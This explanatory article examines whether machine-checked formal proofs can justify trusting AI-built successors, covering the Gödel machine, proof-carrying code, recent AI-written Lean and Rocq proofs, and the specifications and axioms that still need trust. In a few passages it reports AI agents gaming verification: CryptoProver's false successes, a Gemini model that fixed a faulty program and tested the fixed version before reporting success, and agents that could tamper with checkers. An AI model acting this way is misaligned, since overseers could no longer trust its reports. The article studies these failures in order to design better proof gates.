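# Whether machine-generated formal proofs can make AI-built successors trustworthy

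## What does it mean to trust a successor because of a proof?

In the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), trusting a successor because of a proof means letting it start work only after a computer has checked, line by line, a mathematical proof that it is safe or that it is an improvement. A successor is an AI system that an earlier system builds, modifies or approves to take over its work, including a changed version of the earlier system itself. *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), describes a machine that rewrites its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The design was not put into practice, largely because such proofs were too hard to find. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check, and they also do much of the work of building the next AI systems, so researchers have reason to look at the idea again.

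### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is a proof written in a precise logical language, so that a program can check every step. Each line is either an axiom, which is a statement assumed without proof, or the result of applying one of a fixed list of inference rules to earlier lines. One rule, modus ponens, allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Proofs in mathematics journals rarely look like this, because mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in.

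A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs; Lean and Rocq are two examples. Most of the software helps the user find a proof, for instance by filling in routine steps. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. A bug in the rest of the software may waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel works properly.

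A tiny program shows how the pieces fit together. It takes two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns the larger:

larger(a, b) = a if a ≥ b, and b otherwise

To prove anything about this program, its author first needs a specification, a formal statement of what a system must do or must never do. Here the specification could be that, for all natural numbers a and b, these three conditions hold:

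- larger(a, b) ≥ a
- larger(a, b) ≥ b
- larger(a, b) = a or larger(a, b) = b

The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is at least as large as itself and, by assumption, at least as large as b. Otherwise b > a, and the program returns b, which is at least as large as both numbers. In each case the result is also one of the two inputs. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, whereas testing a million pairs would leave infinitely many unchecked.

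A checked proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For this program, the trusted base includes the kernel, the axioms and rules of the logic, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the processor that executes them. A fault in the compiler or processor could produce a wrong answer from a program with a valid proof. The specification also belongs to the trusted base. If its author had forgotten the third condition, a program that returns a + b would meet the specification, because the sum of two natural numbers is never smaller than either of them. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the program would return 5 as the larger of 2 and 3.

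### Why the proof can come from a stranger

Finding a proof can take far more work than checking one. If ten moves are open at every step and the shortest proof has fifty steps, a blind search may have to go through about 10^50 sequences of moves, while a checker only has to examine fifty steps. Good mathematicians and programs do not search blindly, but the imbalance remains. It makes it practical to check a proof without knowing where it came from, and the checker will reject a bad proof from an incompetent or hostile author.

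George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) turned this into a method for running programs from unknown sources. It developed Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), which applied the method to programs that run inside the core of an operating system. The host, the computer that is to run the program, has a public safety policy, which serves as the specification. The policy defines which operations a program may carry out and under what conditions, what will be true when the host calls the program, and what must be true when the program hands back control. The programmer writes the code, proves that it keeps to the policy, and sends the code and proof together.

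When the program arrives, the host computes a single logical formula from its code, called the verification condition. If this formula is provable, the program keeps to the policy. The host then checks that the attached proof proves exactly this formula. If it does, the host can run the program as often as it likes with no further safety checks.

Since the host derives the formula from the code it receives, a sender cannot attach a proof of some easier statement. If an attacker changes the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the changed program also keeps to the policy. The host still has to trust the policy and the checker, though Necula noted that even a naive implementation of his proof-checking rules took only a couple of pages of code. His policy included rules about data types that the host had to accept without proof, so a mistake in them could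 have let a bad program through. Appel and Felty (1999) proposed a version in which the sender proves such rules from a more basic logic, so the host no longer has to trust them.

Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs inside an operating system that pick out the network traffic an application needs. Filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the usual interpreted language, partly because the proofs made run-time checks unnecessary. His other main example was a hand-written machine-code program that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof established that the program reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. It did not establish that the integer is the sum, so a program that returned 0 for every list would also have passed.

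The program's author has to supply the proof. For each loop, someone must state a fact that stays true on every pass, and Necula considered finding such facts the main difficulty in general. He doubted that proving things about finished programs this way would scale to programs of realistic size, and had more hope for compilers that produce the proof while translating the code. The author can also change the program to make the proof easier, for example by adding a check before a risky memory access.

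If the program to be run is an AI system instead of a packet filter, the host becomes a proof gate, which lets a successor run only if an accompanying proof passes the checker. Whoever or whatever built the successor would have to find the proof.

### The Gödel machine

In Necula's scheme the author and the host are separate parties, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, puts both on one computer. It runs two programs side by side. A solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world. A proof searcher looks for rewrites of the machine's software, including its own code, together with proofs that they are worth making.

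The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer supplies at the start. They describe the hardware, that is, how each instruction changes the contents of memory from one moment to the next. They describe the initial software, which is possible without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. They state what the designer knows about the environment, if only that it follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set. They also define the utility, the quantity that the machine is to maximise. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

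u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the current time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value under μ, the distribution that governs the environment. The sum takes computing time into account, since the machine might have used the hours it spends searching for proofs to earn reward instead.

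The searcher tests short programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one builds a proof using a handful of special instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, another applies an inference rule to two earlier lines, and a third records the contents of part of the machine's memory, with a time stamp, as a theorem. No instruction can add an invalid line, so the machine does not need to check the finished proof. Many techniques run forever or lead nowhere, so the searcher works in rounds. It gives each technique time in proportion to a weight that favours short techniques, and it doubles the total time from round to round.

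The search goes on until some technique arrives at a target theorem. This is a statement about a particular replacement program and a particular moment t₁ in the near future:

u(switch to the replacement at t₁) > u(keep running the present software at t₁)

When a line of this form appears, a small routine checks that enough time remains before t₁. It then sets a switch bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to the replacement. The replacement may overwrite everything except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It can change the solver, the searcher, the axioms and even the utility function. But the machine cannot inflate its rewards by adopting a more generous utility function, because the proof has to show that the change is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine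 changes as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse.

Schmidhuber proved that every switch of this kind is globally optimal, in the sense that it beats everything the machine could expect from waiting. This is because "keep running the present software" includes continuing the search, which may find a better replacement next week. Suppose that a replacement would speed the machine up by 5 percent but would rule out a doubling of speed that the old searcher was about to find. Then switching is worse than waiting, the target theorem is false, and sound axioms will not yield a proof of it.

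Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees much less than the best possible software. The result is relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher that the machine started with, and the machine never makes a valuable change if it can't find a proof that justifies it. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. For a switch to new software to be good in the real world, the axioms must also be true. For example, an axiom that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward is consistent, but if the lever breaks after a year, the machine may have a valid proof for a bad policy.

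### Why the machine stayed on paper

The axioms about the environment are the harder of the two problems. Nobody has a set of axioms about ordinary surroundings, with people, markets and software, that would prove that some change to a complex program will raise its expected lifetime reward. Schmidhuber argued that any assumption about the world that scientists can write a paper about can also become an axiom, which seems right in principle. But his own example of an easy target theorem assumes a world where a simple action brings a reward every time.

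Even with good axioms, the search would have been impractically slow. Schmidhuber guarantees that if some technique can find the required proofs in a certain time, the searcher will need at most a constant multiple of that time. For a technique of length l in a language with K instructions, the constant is about K^l. With ten instructions and a technique a hundred instructions long, this comes to 10^100. He criticised rival designs for constants of this sort and pointed out that the Gödel machine, unlike them, could replace its searcher with a faster one, though it would still have to find the proof for that replacement with the slow searcher. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should build in so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

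Ten years later, when Luke Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed a member of Schmidhuber's group who was building a Gödel machine, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, the implementation was still unfinished. Steunebrink had built a system that gives a program about 50 million opportunities a second, on a desktop computer, to stop and inspect and alter running code. He still had to describe the system's workings inside the system itself. He did not know how well automatic provers would handle proofs about running code that contains the prover. He also mentioned that Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, might be a theoretical obstacle. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that programs now named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests and statistical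 estimates instead of proofs.

### Three claims about a successor

Schmidhuber's machine was to do all its own development. AI companies have come some way towards that by other means. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the human one. The figure measures running time, not progress. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. But agents now do a large amount of the coding and experimental work at a company that is building the next generation of agents.

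The question now is whether people, or an AI system acting for them, could accept a successor because of a checked proof, without having to trust the system that built the successor. The answer depends on what was proved, and three claims are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that the successor's code is correct, meaning that the program does what its specification requires on a mathematical model of the computer that runs it. The proofs about larger(a, b) and Necula's packet filters are of this kind. An AI system contains a lot of ordinary code that such proofs could cover, such as the code that limits which files the system can open. Proving such claims takes axioms about the hardware but hardly any about the outside world, so they are within reach of existing methods.

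Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI aim at a much stronger claim, that the successor's behaviour is safe. Correct code does not guarantee this. A bug-free e-mail program will deliver a fraudulent message as reliably as an honest one. To prove that behaviour is safe, someone must define harm formally and describe the world in which the system acts, so the missing axioms of the Gödel machine become a problem again. Current AI systems add a difficulty that Schmidhuber's design did not face, because much of what they do comes from learned weights, the numbers that training leaves in a neural network. A proof about the hand-written code around the network may establish very little about those weights.

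The remaining claim is that the successor will itself choose safe successors. A system might do no harm directly and still approve a replacement that does, in which case the proof gate would have delayed the harm by one generation. Researchers use the word "tiling" for the persistence of an agent's safety properties through a chain of successors. The possible mistakes differ depending on whether the successor is a rewrite or a separate system. Steunebrink pointed out to Muehlhauser that a machine that alters itself in place may be unable to undo the change, while a separate successor may be impossible to halt if it turns out to be both flawed and powerful.

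The Gödel machine's utility covers the rest of the machine's life, including later rewrites. Schmidhuber concluded that a proof in favour of one change automatically takes into account all the changes that follow from it, so the safe choice of successors needs no separate proof. But to find such a proof, the searcher has to reason about what the new software will do once it has found proofs of its own. Necula's host never had to do this, because a packet filter does not choose other programs.

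## What can AI systems now prove?

The Gödel machine's searcher looked for proofs more or less blindly. Today's provers use language models, which have learned from a great deal of mathematics and code and can guess the next step of a proof far better than chance. Since September 2026, such systems have written formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, the absence of crashes in parts of 123 software libraries, and security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal.

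### How the provers work

A prover of this kind is a language model connected to a proof assistant. Suppose it has to prove in Lean that larger(a, b) ≥ a, the first condition on the small program discussed above. The model might write a draft that replaces "larger" with its definition and then uses the fact that a ≥ a. Lean runs the draft and returns an error, together with the goal that is still open, which is to show that b ≥ a when a ≥ b is false. In response, the model adds a line that calls Lean's built-in procedure for simple arithmetic and submits the proof again. No goals remain, and the kernel accepts the proof.

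The method works because Lean's error messages identify the exact step where a proof failed. A language model gets no such reliable signal when it makes a mistake in an essay. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called proof writing one of the best applications of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and forces the model to try again.

Proving a hard theorem may take thousands of calls to Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that, across several hundred problems the company's system solved, the average proof had 924 lines and 18 theorems or lemmas (intermediate theorems) and required 2,538 calls to Lean. Proofs took between two and a half minutes and almost three days, and cost between 9 cents and $1,469 each.

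Early systems of this type relied on models trained specially for proving. General-purpose coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs on their own, now do well without such training, as *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes. Besides drafting and correcting proofs, the agents search libraries of proved theorems. Lean's main library is Mathlib, a large collection that mathematicians maintain together.

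For long proofs, the agents also divide the work. They write down lemmas that together imply the target, then prove each lemma separately, splitting it further where necessary. An agent that uses a lemma needs its statement but not its proof, so many agents can work in parallel. If a lemma turns out to be false, the agents have to change the plan, but proofs that don't depend on it remain valid.

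Someone must also check that the finished proof proves the right theorem. An agent that can edit files could in principle change the file that contains the theorem or tamper with Lean itself. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test in which agents attempt unproved conjectures about integer sequences, guards against this by running the check separately from the agent. Only the text of the proof leaves the agent's machine. A clean copy of Lean compiles it, a fresh kernel rechecks every declaration, and the checking program allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

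Such cheating has occurred. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system whose agents at first reported some false successes. Its developers added gates that reject any change that weakens the claim, enlarges the trusted base or breaks another module. The agents then completed proofs for two cryptographic libraries without changing the executable code. The developers note that the gates block only the tricks they thought of. Anyone who designs a proof gate for AI-built successors has the same problem, and the system writing those proofs may be more resourceful than CryptoProver's agents.

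### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. A reviewer had found a gap in an earlier version two months into checking it, and Wiles took about a year to close it. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write the proof in Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years, and the plan for the initial phase alone fills 86 pages.

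Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the AI company's agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. Dozens of agents, running an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. For comparison, Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq, a landmark in its time, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

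The first attempts failed because the agents, after some early progress, lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project recovered with the help of Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind the project, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which, and the agents use it to decide what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so that agents can find and reuse theorems that other agents have already proved.

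Anthropic reports that human mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions from Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. But the agents were following an existing proof, a simplified version of Wiles's that Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had written for human readers. They had to fill in the steps that human readers skip and formalize a large body of background mathematics for the first time. Formalizing a known proof is different from discovering one, and Anthropic contrasts the project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

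Provers that work in Lean have also found new proofs. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that resolved long-standing open problems on its own, and a computer checked every proof. So provers can succeed without a human proof to follow, though having one is a large advantage.

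Lean checked the whole Fermat proof, which uses only the three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of it. A reader who trusts Lean therefore needs to understand only that short statement, not the 13 million lines behind it. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement for centuries, but for most software, and certainly for a new AI system, someone must first write the statement to be proved.

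### Crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's security researchers, working with a company called Theorem, found a ready supply of statements in fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes its input to some part of a library, and whoever wrote it presumably believed that no input should make it crash. The researchers turned that belief into a theorem:

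for every input x under 64 MB, the entry point, run on x, exits normally

Here "exits normally" excludes crashes, failed assertions (checks programmers write into their code) and memory-safety errors, such as reading memory the program isn't allowed to access. There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB, far too many to test.

According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and that the work took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*,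 2026), which is about 14 times the length of the Fermat proof, or some 750,000 lines per entry point. For cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, the proof reportedly runs to about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or some 1,600 lines of proof per line of code.

The theorems are about machine code, the instructions that the processor executes. The compiler does not have to be trusted, because any fault it introduced would be in the code being examined. The proofs rely instead on a formal model of the machine. The researchers chose RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set, and modelled each program as a single thread running under Linux with a fixed memory budget.

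The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so a library may have bugs in functions that those entry points never reach. Like Necula's proof about the list-adding program, it also doesn't show whether the answers are right, unless the test happened to check them. Claude patched some of the bugs it found, and for those libraries the proof applies to the patched code. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so 239 is the number of successes, not a success rate.

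Another limitation is that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas the proofs concern RISC-V programs built with a smaller C library called musl. Leip (2026) quotes this admission from the Anthropic work in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. His firm, the security company Zellic, wanted to prove a property of a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. Leip reports that such a program executes around ten times as many distinct instructions as its RISC-V counterpart before it reaches its first line of C. One routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions with 4 jumps in musl, but 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the glibc version, which programmers had optimised for a particular family of processors.

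Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published a proof at the end of October. They believe it is the first to cover a whole run of this kind. The theorem has a fair number of assumptions, including that the processor is the same model as the one in their test machine and that the operating system doesn't refuse requests for memory. It also still holds if the program crashes during glibc's start-up, before the programmer's own code begins. Even so, a small team built a usable model of the most common desktop processor in about six weeks, with AI doing much of the work.

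### From crashes to correctness and security

Functional correctness, which the proof about larger(a, b) established for a tiny program, is a stronger property than not crashing. Cryptography suits it well, since official standards already define what each algorithm should compute. Microsoft is writing new parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the programming language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions, and agents and automatic tools prove theorems about them. Son Ho, who works on the project, said in slides from a June talk by Lean (2026), "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that people review the formal versions of the standards.

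*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes work with the same tools in which agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, not counting statements and definitions. Most of the proofs came from Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model than the one behind the Fermat proof. Proofs under 100 lines make up more than half of those lines, and the longest proof has about 1,100. The developers put the average cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms.

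The most ambitious result so far concerns Signal. Researchers had already spent years proving things about Signal's protocol, the abstract recipe for exchanging keys and messages, but a sound protocol does not help users if a programmer makes a mistake in implementing it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) uses the Google DeepMind system of the same name to connect the protocol's security to the unmodified machine code of libsignal, the library that implements it.

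An agent under human guidance writes the specifications in Lean, and people review them. A separate formal model describes how AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set, behaves. A team of agents then searches for proofs, and a gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Because the kernel checks these, people need to read only the trusted specifications and machine description, which total about 26,000 lines.

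The theorems include forward secrecy, which keeps past messages secret if a key leaks later, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device. Some proofs are computational, showing that any attacker with realistic computing power is very unlikely to succeed if the underlying ciphers are sound. Others are symbolic, and assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key. The symbolic model is simpler but weaker, because it leaves out more of what a real attacker could try. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the result against future quantum computers, which covers the secrecy of the initial handshake, is symbolic.

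The researchers also put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into test copies of the code. In both cases the system formally proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This is a useful test of the specifications, because if they were so weak that almost any program satisfied them, the faulty versions would probably have satisfied them too.

The agents verified a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The verification does not cover group chats, key generation, the phone apps, or attacks that measure timing or power use, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The project took four weeks, and the agents marked about 1 percent of the material for closer human review.

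In most of these projects, people keep control of the specifications. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that build and repair Rocq proofs about a widely used compression library. The agents may suggest changes to a specification, but they can use a change only after a person approves it. They finished 22 proofs, covering the core of the decoder. For one function, the proof covers a rewritten version because the verification tool does not support the original's unusual control flow.

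In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy the standard Python interpreter into Lean function by function, and test each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. By November the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean and finished 16 percent of the interpreter. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt memory. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only the tests support the claim that the real C code behaves the same way. The method is therefore good for finding bugs, but it is a weaker basis for trust than the proofs about Signal's machine code.

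### Benchmarks

Benchmarks measure the same abilities on small problems of a standard size, and the top scores on several of them are nearing the maximum. Verina consists of 189 short programming tasks in Lean. When it appeared in 2025, the best language model tested proved fewer than 4 percent of the theorems at the first attempt. Logical Intelligence now lists 100 percent for its own prover and 96.8 percent for Aristotle, a rival system from Harmonic. By May 2026, agents had also come close to a full score on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems of which the first models had completely solved one.

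The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 is larger, with more than 12,000 formal specifications. For each one, a model has to write both the program and the proof. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27 percent of those in Lean. Given the Verina results, current agents would probably do much better on the Lean tasks. Scores have been lower on tasks from whole software repositories, where one proof may depend on definitions in dozens of files.

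*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* warns that an agent with internet access may find a benchmark solution online instead of working it out, and that faults in the test equipment can distort average scores. Copying matters less for the question of successors than for a contest between companies, since a checked proof is no worse for having been copied.

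### The price of a proof

Before AI, the standard example of verified software was seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the CompCert compiler took about three person-years and that its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

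AI has reduced the labour of writing proofs but made the proofs longer. Some of the extra length comes from verifying machine code, where a single line of C may become many instructions and the proof must track every register and memory address. Some also comes from the agents, which write at greater length than people and have little reason to be brief if no one will read the result. Line counts are also a rough measure. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced "over three million lines" of proof for the Signal project, less than half the figure in the paper.

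At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, which no company would pay for. At a few dollars per line, it would cost a few million dollars, which an AI company could easily afford. But that price comes from cryptographic code, which is compact and has published standards to serve as specifications. At cJSON's ratio of proof to code, a million lines of code would need 1.6 billion lines of proof, and a computer would have to check them all. Google told reporters that the AlphaProof Code approach is computationally demanding, and Swarat Chaudhuri, who led the work, said there is "a long distance to go" before it covers the world's software.

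The effort needed for a proof does not always grow in proportion to a program's size. If every function has its own specification, agents can prove each function separately, and a change to one leaves the other proofs intact as long as its specification stays the same. This matters for successors because developers change AI systems all the time and would have to repair the proofs after each change. Agents can do the repairs too, as they did for the compression library. Proving functions separately works less well for properties that depend on interactions among many parts, and these properties are likely to require most of the hard work in a large system.

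Most of the software projects also chose targets that met three conditions. The code stayed fixed while the agents worked on it. The property could be stated precisely, either because a standard defined it or because it was as simple as not crashing. And there was a formal model of how the code runs. The proofs about machine code used a model of a processor, and those about SymCrypt and the compression library used a formal model of the programming language. Parts of the software around an AI system meet these conditions, but AI systems do most of their computing on graphics processors, which none of these projects modelled. The learned weights raise separate difficulties, and the Gödel machine's target theorem would also need the missing axioms about the outside world.

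## What must still be trusted once a proof has been checked?

After a kernel accepts a proof, relying on the result still means trusting the specification, the formal model of the machine and its surroundings, the axioms, the kernel itself, and the hardware and software that ran the check. AI systems have made long proofs easy to produce, but a longer proof does not correct a mistake in any of these.

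In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, who started the community project on Fermat's Last Theorem, responded in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. Does the formal statement match the informal claim? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only the axioms that its readers expect? Does a second kernel accept it? A computer can do most of the work of answering the last three, but the first needs someone who knows what the theorem was meant to say.

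### Errors in the specification

Buzzard illustrates the first question with this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

A Lean statement that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in the natural numbers looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a false statement can be well formed. Someone would probably notice the error soon, since nobody could prove the statement.

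Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Naskrecki, in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, gives an example in which the intended theorem is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal version covers only primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts a short proof. A successor's specification could go wrong in the same way if, for example, it required the system to halt whenever a certain memory cell contained 4, but the operators' stop button wrote 5. The proof would be valid even though the button did nothing. Specification writers can guard against this by finding a realistic case that meets all the assumptions. They can also confirm that a program with a known fault fails, as the Signal researchers did with two old bugs.

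A short statement may also rest on long definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This makes sense for a classification, because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave the list incomplete and the theorem false. The same reasoning would not work for most safety specifications, because leaving out a kind of harm makes a specification easier to prove. A successful proof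 is therefore little evidence that the specification covers every harm it should.

Sometimes the formal statement differs from the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state that theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, though a hurried reader could easily assume it did. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The site has since corrected them.

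Language models translate requirements from English into Lean fairly well, but they can't guarantee that the meaning is preserved. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that they may misuse the formal language, cover only the common cases, or omit part of the sentence. The paper combines language models with fuzz testing to check whether a formula matches the sentence. That does not help when the sentence is ambiguous, since two different formulas may both be faithful to it.

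Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no program can translate faithfully in every case. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then makes an elementary claim about 1/(n + 1). The text has a definite meaning only if such an n exists. A faithful translator would have to determine whether it does, and work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general way to tell whether such equations have solutions, implies that no program can do this for every equation. A translation that skips this check still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The result doesn't rule out a translator that handles ordinary requirements correctly and asks a person when it is unsure.

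So people have to read the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes this division of labour for overseeing AI systems in general, with a verifier checking the answer and a person checking the question. This works only if the question, here the specification, is short enough to read. A patient team could read the trusted part of the Signal project, which is about 26,000 lines.

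### The model of the machine and its surroundings

A proof about software concerns a formal copy of the software running on a formal model of a machine. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes the property that people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality. There is a gap between each level and the next. The kernel that checks the proof cannot close the gap between the implementation and physical reality, because it has no access to the physical machine.

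*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by specialists in formal methods, explains how a copy of existing code in a proof assistant's language can differ from the original. Whether an engineer makes the copy automatically or by hand, someone must show that the two versions behave alike. A language model doing the rewriting may simplify the code without saying so and then prove things about the simpler version. In an example from the post, an early version of Gemini was asked to write a test for a sorting program with a deliberate fault. It corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version, and reported success. The usual defence is to compare the original and the copy on many inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did for the Python interpreter. This makes a large discrepancy unlikely but leaves rare inputs untested.

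The modeller must also decide how much of the world to include. A C program depends on a compiler, the compiled program depends on a chip, and a nuclear reactor's controller depends on the temperature in the core. Attackers can exploit whatever the model omits. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which a standard processor model does not allow for. A more detailed model would cover the attack, but people would then have to read and check the description of the chip as part of the statement.

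One way to avoid this is to assume very little. If a proof holds however the compiler treats fractions, its readers don't need to know what the compiler does. But *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that useful properties often depend on fairly specific facts about the layer below, and that it can be very hard to establish that those facts are reasonable assumptions. The engineers who know the hardware are best placed to catch a wrong assumption, but they may have no training in formal proof.

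### The axioms

Lean's logic has three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying how. The third lets mathematicians treat different descriptions of the same thing as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 stand for one fraction. Few people worry about these axioms. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales reassures readers by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and how to translate that type theory back into set theory with some very large infinite sets added. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore produce a contradiction in the extended set theory, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

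Additional axioms can make a checked proof untrustworthy. If two axioms contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. An unfinished Lean proof also relies on an extra axiom, which stands in for the missing part. A single command lists all the axioms behind a theorem, so a proof gate can reject any proof that uses an axiom outside an approved list. The command does not check whether the approved axioms are true, so someone who knows the subject has to judge any that describe a processor or the outside world.

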